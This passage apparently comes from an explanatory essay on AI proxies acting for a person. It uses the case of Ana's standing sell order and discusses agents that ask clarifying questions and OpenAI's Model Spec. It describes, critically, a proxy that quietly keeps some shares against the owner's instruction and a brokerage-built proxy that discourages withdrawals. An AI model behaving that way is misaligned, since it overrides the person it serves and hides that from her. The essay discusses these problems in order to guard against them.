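The trained agent gained about 1.5 percentage points per question over the one that never asked. The agent that always asked put 13 extra questions to the user, which added only about 0.6 points each. Some were pointless, such as whether the stove was on medium heat, which the agent could have checked itself.

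To train the agent, Patel and colleagues compared its choices with those of a second model that knew the user's preferences. When the choices differed, the agent had to think of a question that might have helped. The researchers kept the question as a training example only if it made the agent more likely to make the second model's choice. As in the calculation for Ana, a question is useful if it can change the action.

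Even the model that was given every preference satisfied only about two-thirds of them, because it left out steps such as buttering the toast. The test used a Llama 3.1 model, and newer models would probably do better. Still, asking Ana a good question helps only if the proxy acts on her answer.

### Company rules

OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that a new part of the document explains how conversations and memories should also inform a model's view of what someone intends and prefers. As Mowshowitz summarises it, a model should use this context without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of a request. If the model expects that the user might not endorse a request on reflection, it should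 check.

For Ana, the forecast of regret and the old rule would therefore both be reasons to check with her before selling, since she wrote the rule for a night like this. If she confirmed the order, the proxy should sell. A proxy that quietly kept half her shares would be doing what the Spec warns against when it describes a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, OpenAI gave a related reason for having models follow instructions. If the company trained them to obey only instructions that fit its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality for everyone. The same applies to personal decisions, since a proxy that obeyed only prudent orders would apply its developer's idea of prudence to Ana's savings.

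These rules describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade press article, quotes the company's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Someone who builds a proxy on one of them would have to test whether it checks with its principal and then does what she says.

Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's principles and rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Good character alone doesn't settle what to do about Ana's order, since a kind and honest friend might respect her decision or try to protect her from it. If the proxy follows a rule, Ana knows more clearly beforehand what will happen once she confirms. Character may be more useful when the proxy asks her to confirm, because it has to remind a frightened person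 of her old rule without lecturing her.

### Where a personal proxy differs

Rules for a general assistant can fit a proxy badly, because the assistant may answer to several parties. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers can add their own within those, and users direct the work within both. If a brokerage built Ana's proxy, the brokerage would be the developer and could restrict which of her instructions the proxy followed. It might also have the proxy discourage customers from withdrawing their money, which a human agent's duty of loyalty would ordinarily forbid.

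A general assistant may also treat whoever writes to it as its user, as Sarah Baldeo's clone did with her son. Ana's proxy should take instructions about her savings only from her or someone she has authorised.

An assistant's user is also usually at the keyboard and can answer at once, whereas a proxy may ask its question while its principal is asleep or on a plane. The designer then has to decide what the proxy does if no reply comes. If Ana's proxy holds her shares until she answers, and she has put her phone away, the question has the same effect as overriding her instruction.

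The proxy should therefore give its question a deadline, which Ana could set in advance. It might tell her that it will place the sell order in five minutes, remind her of the old rule, and ask whether she wants to change anything. If she doesn't reply, it should sell the shares in her trading account, because the rule still stands. If it is considering a purchase she never ordered, it should wait for her reply.
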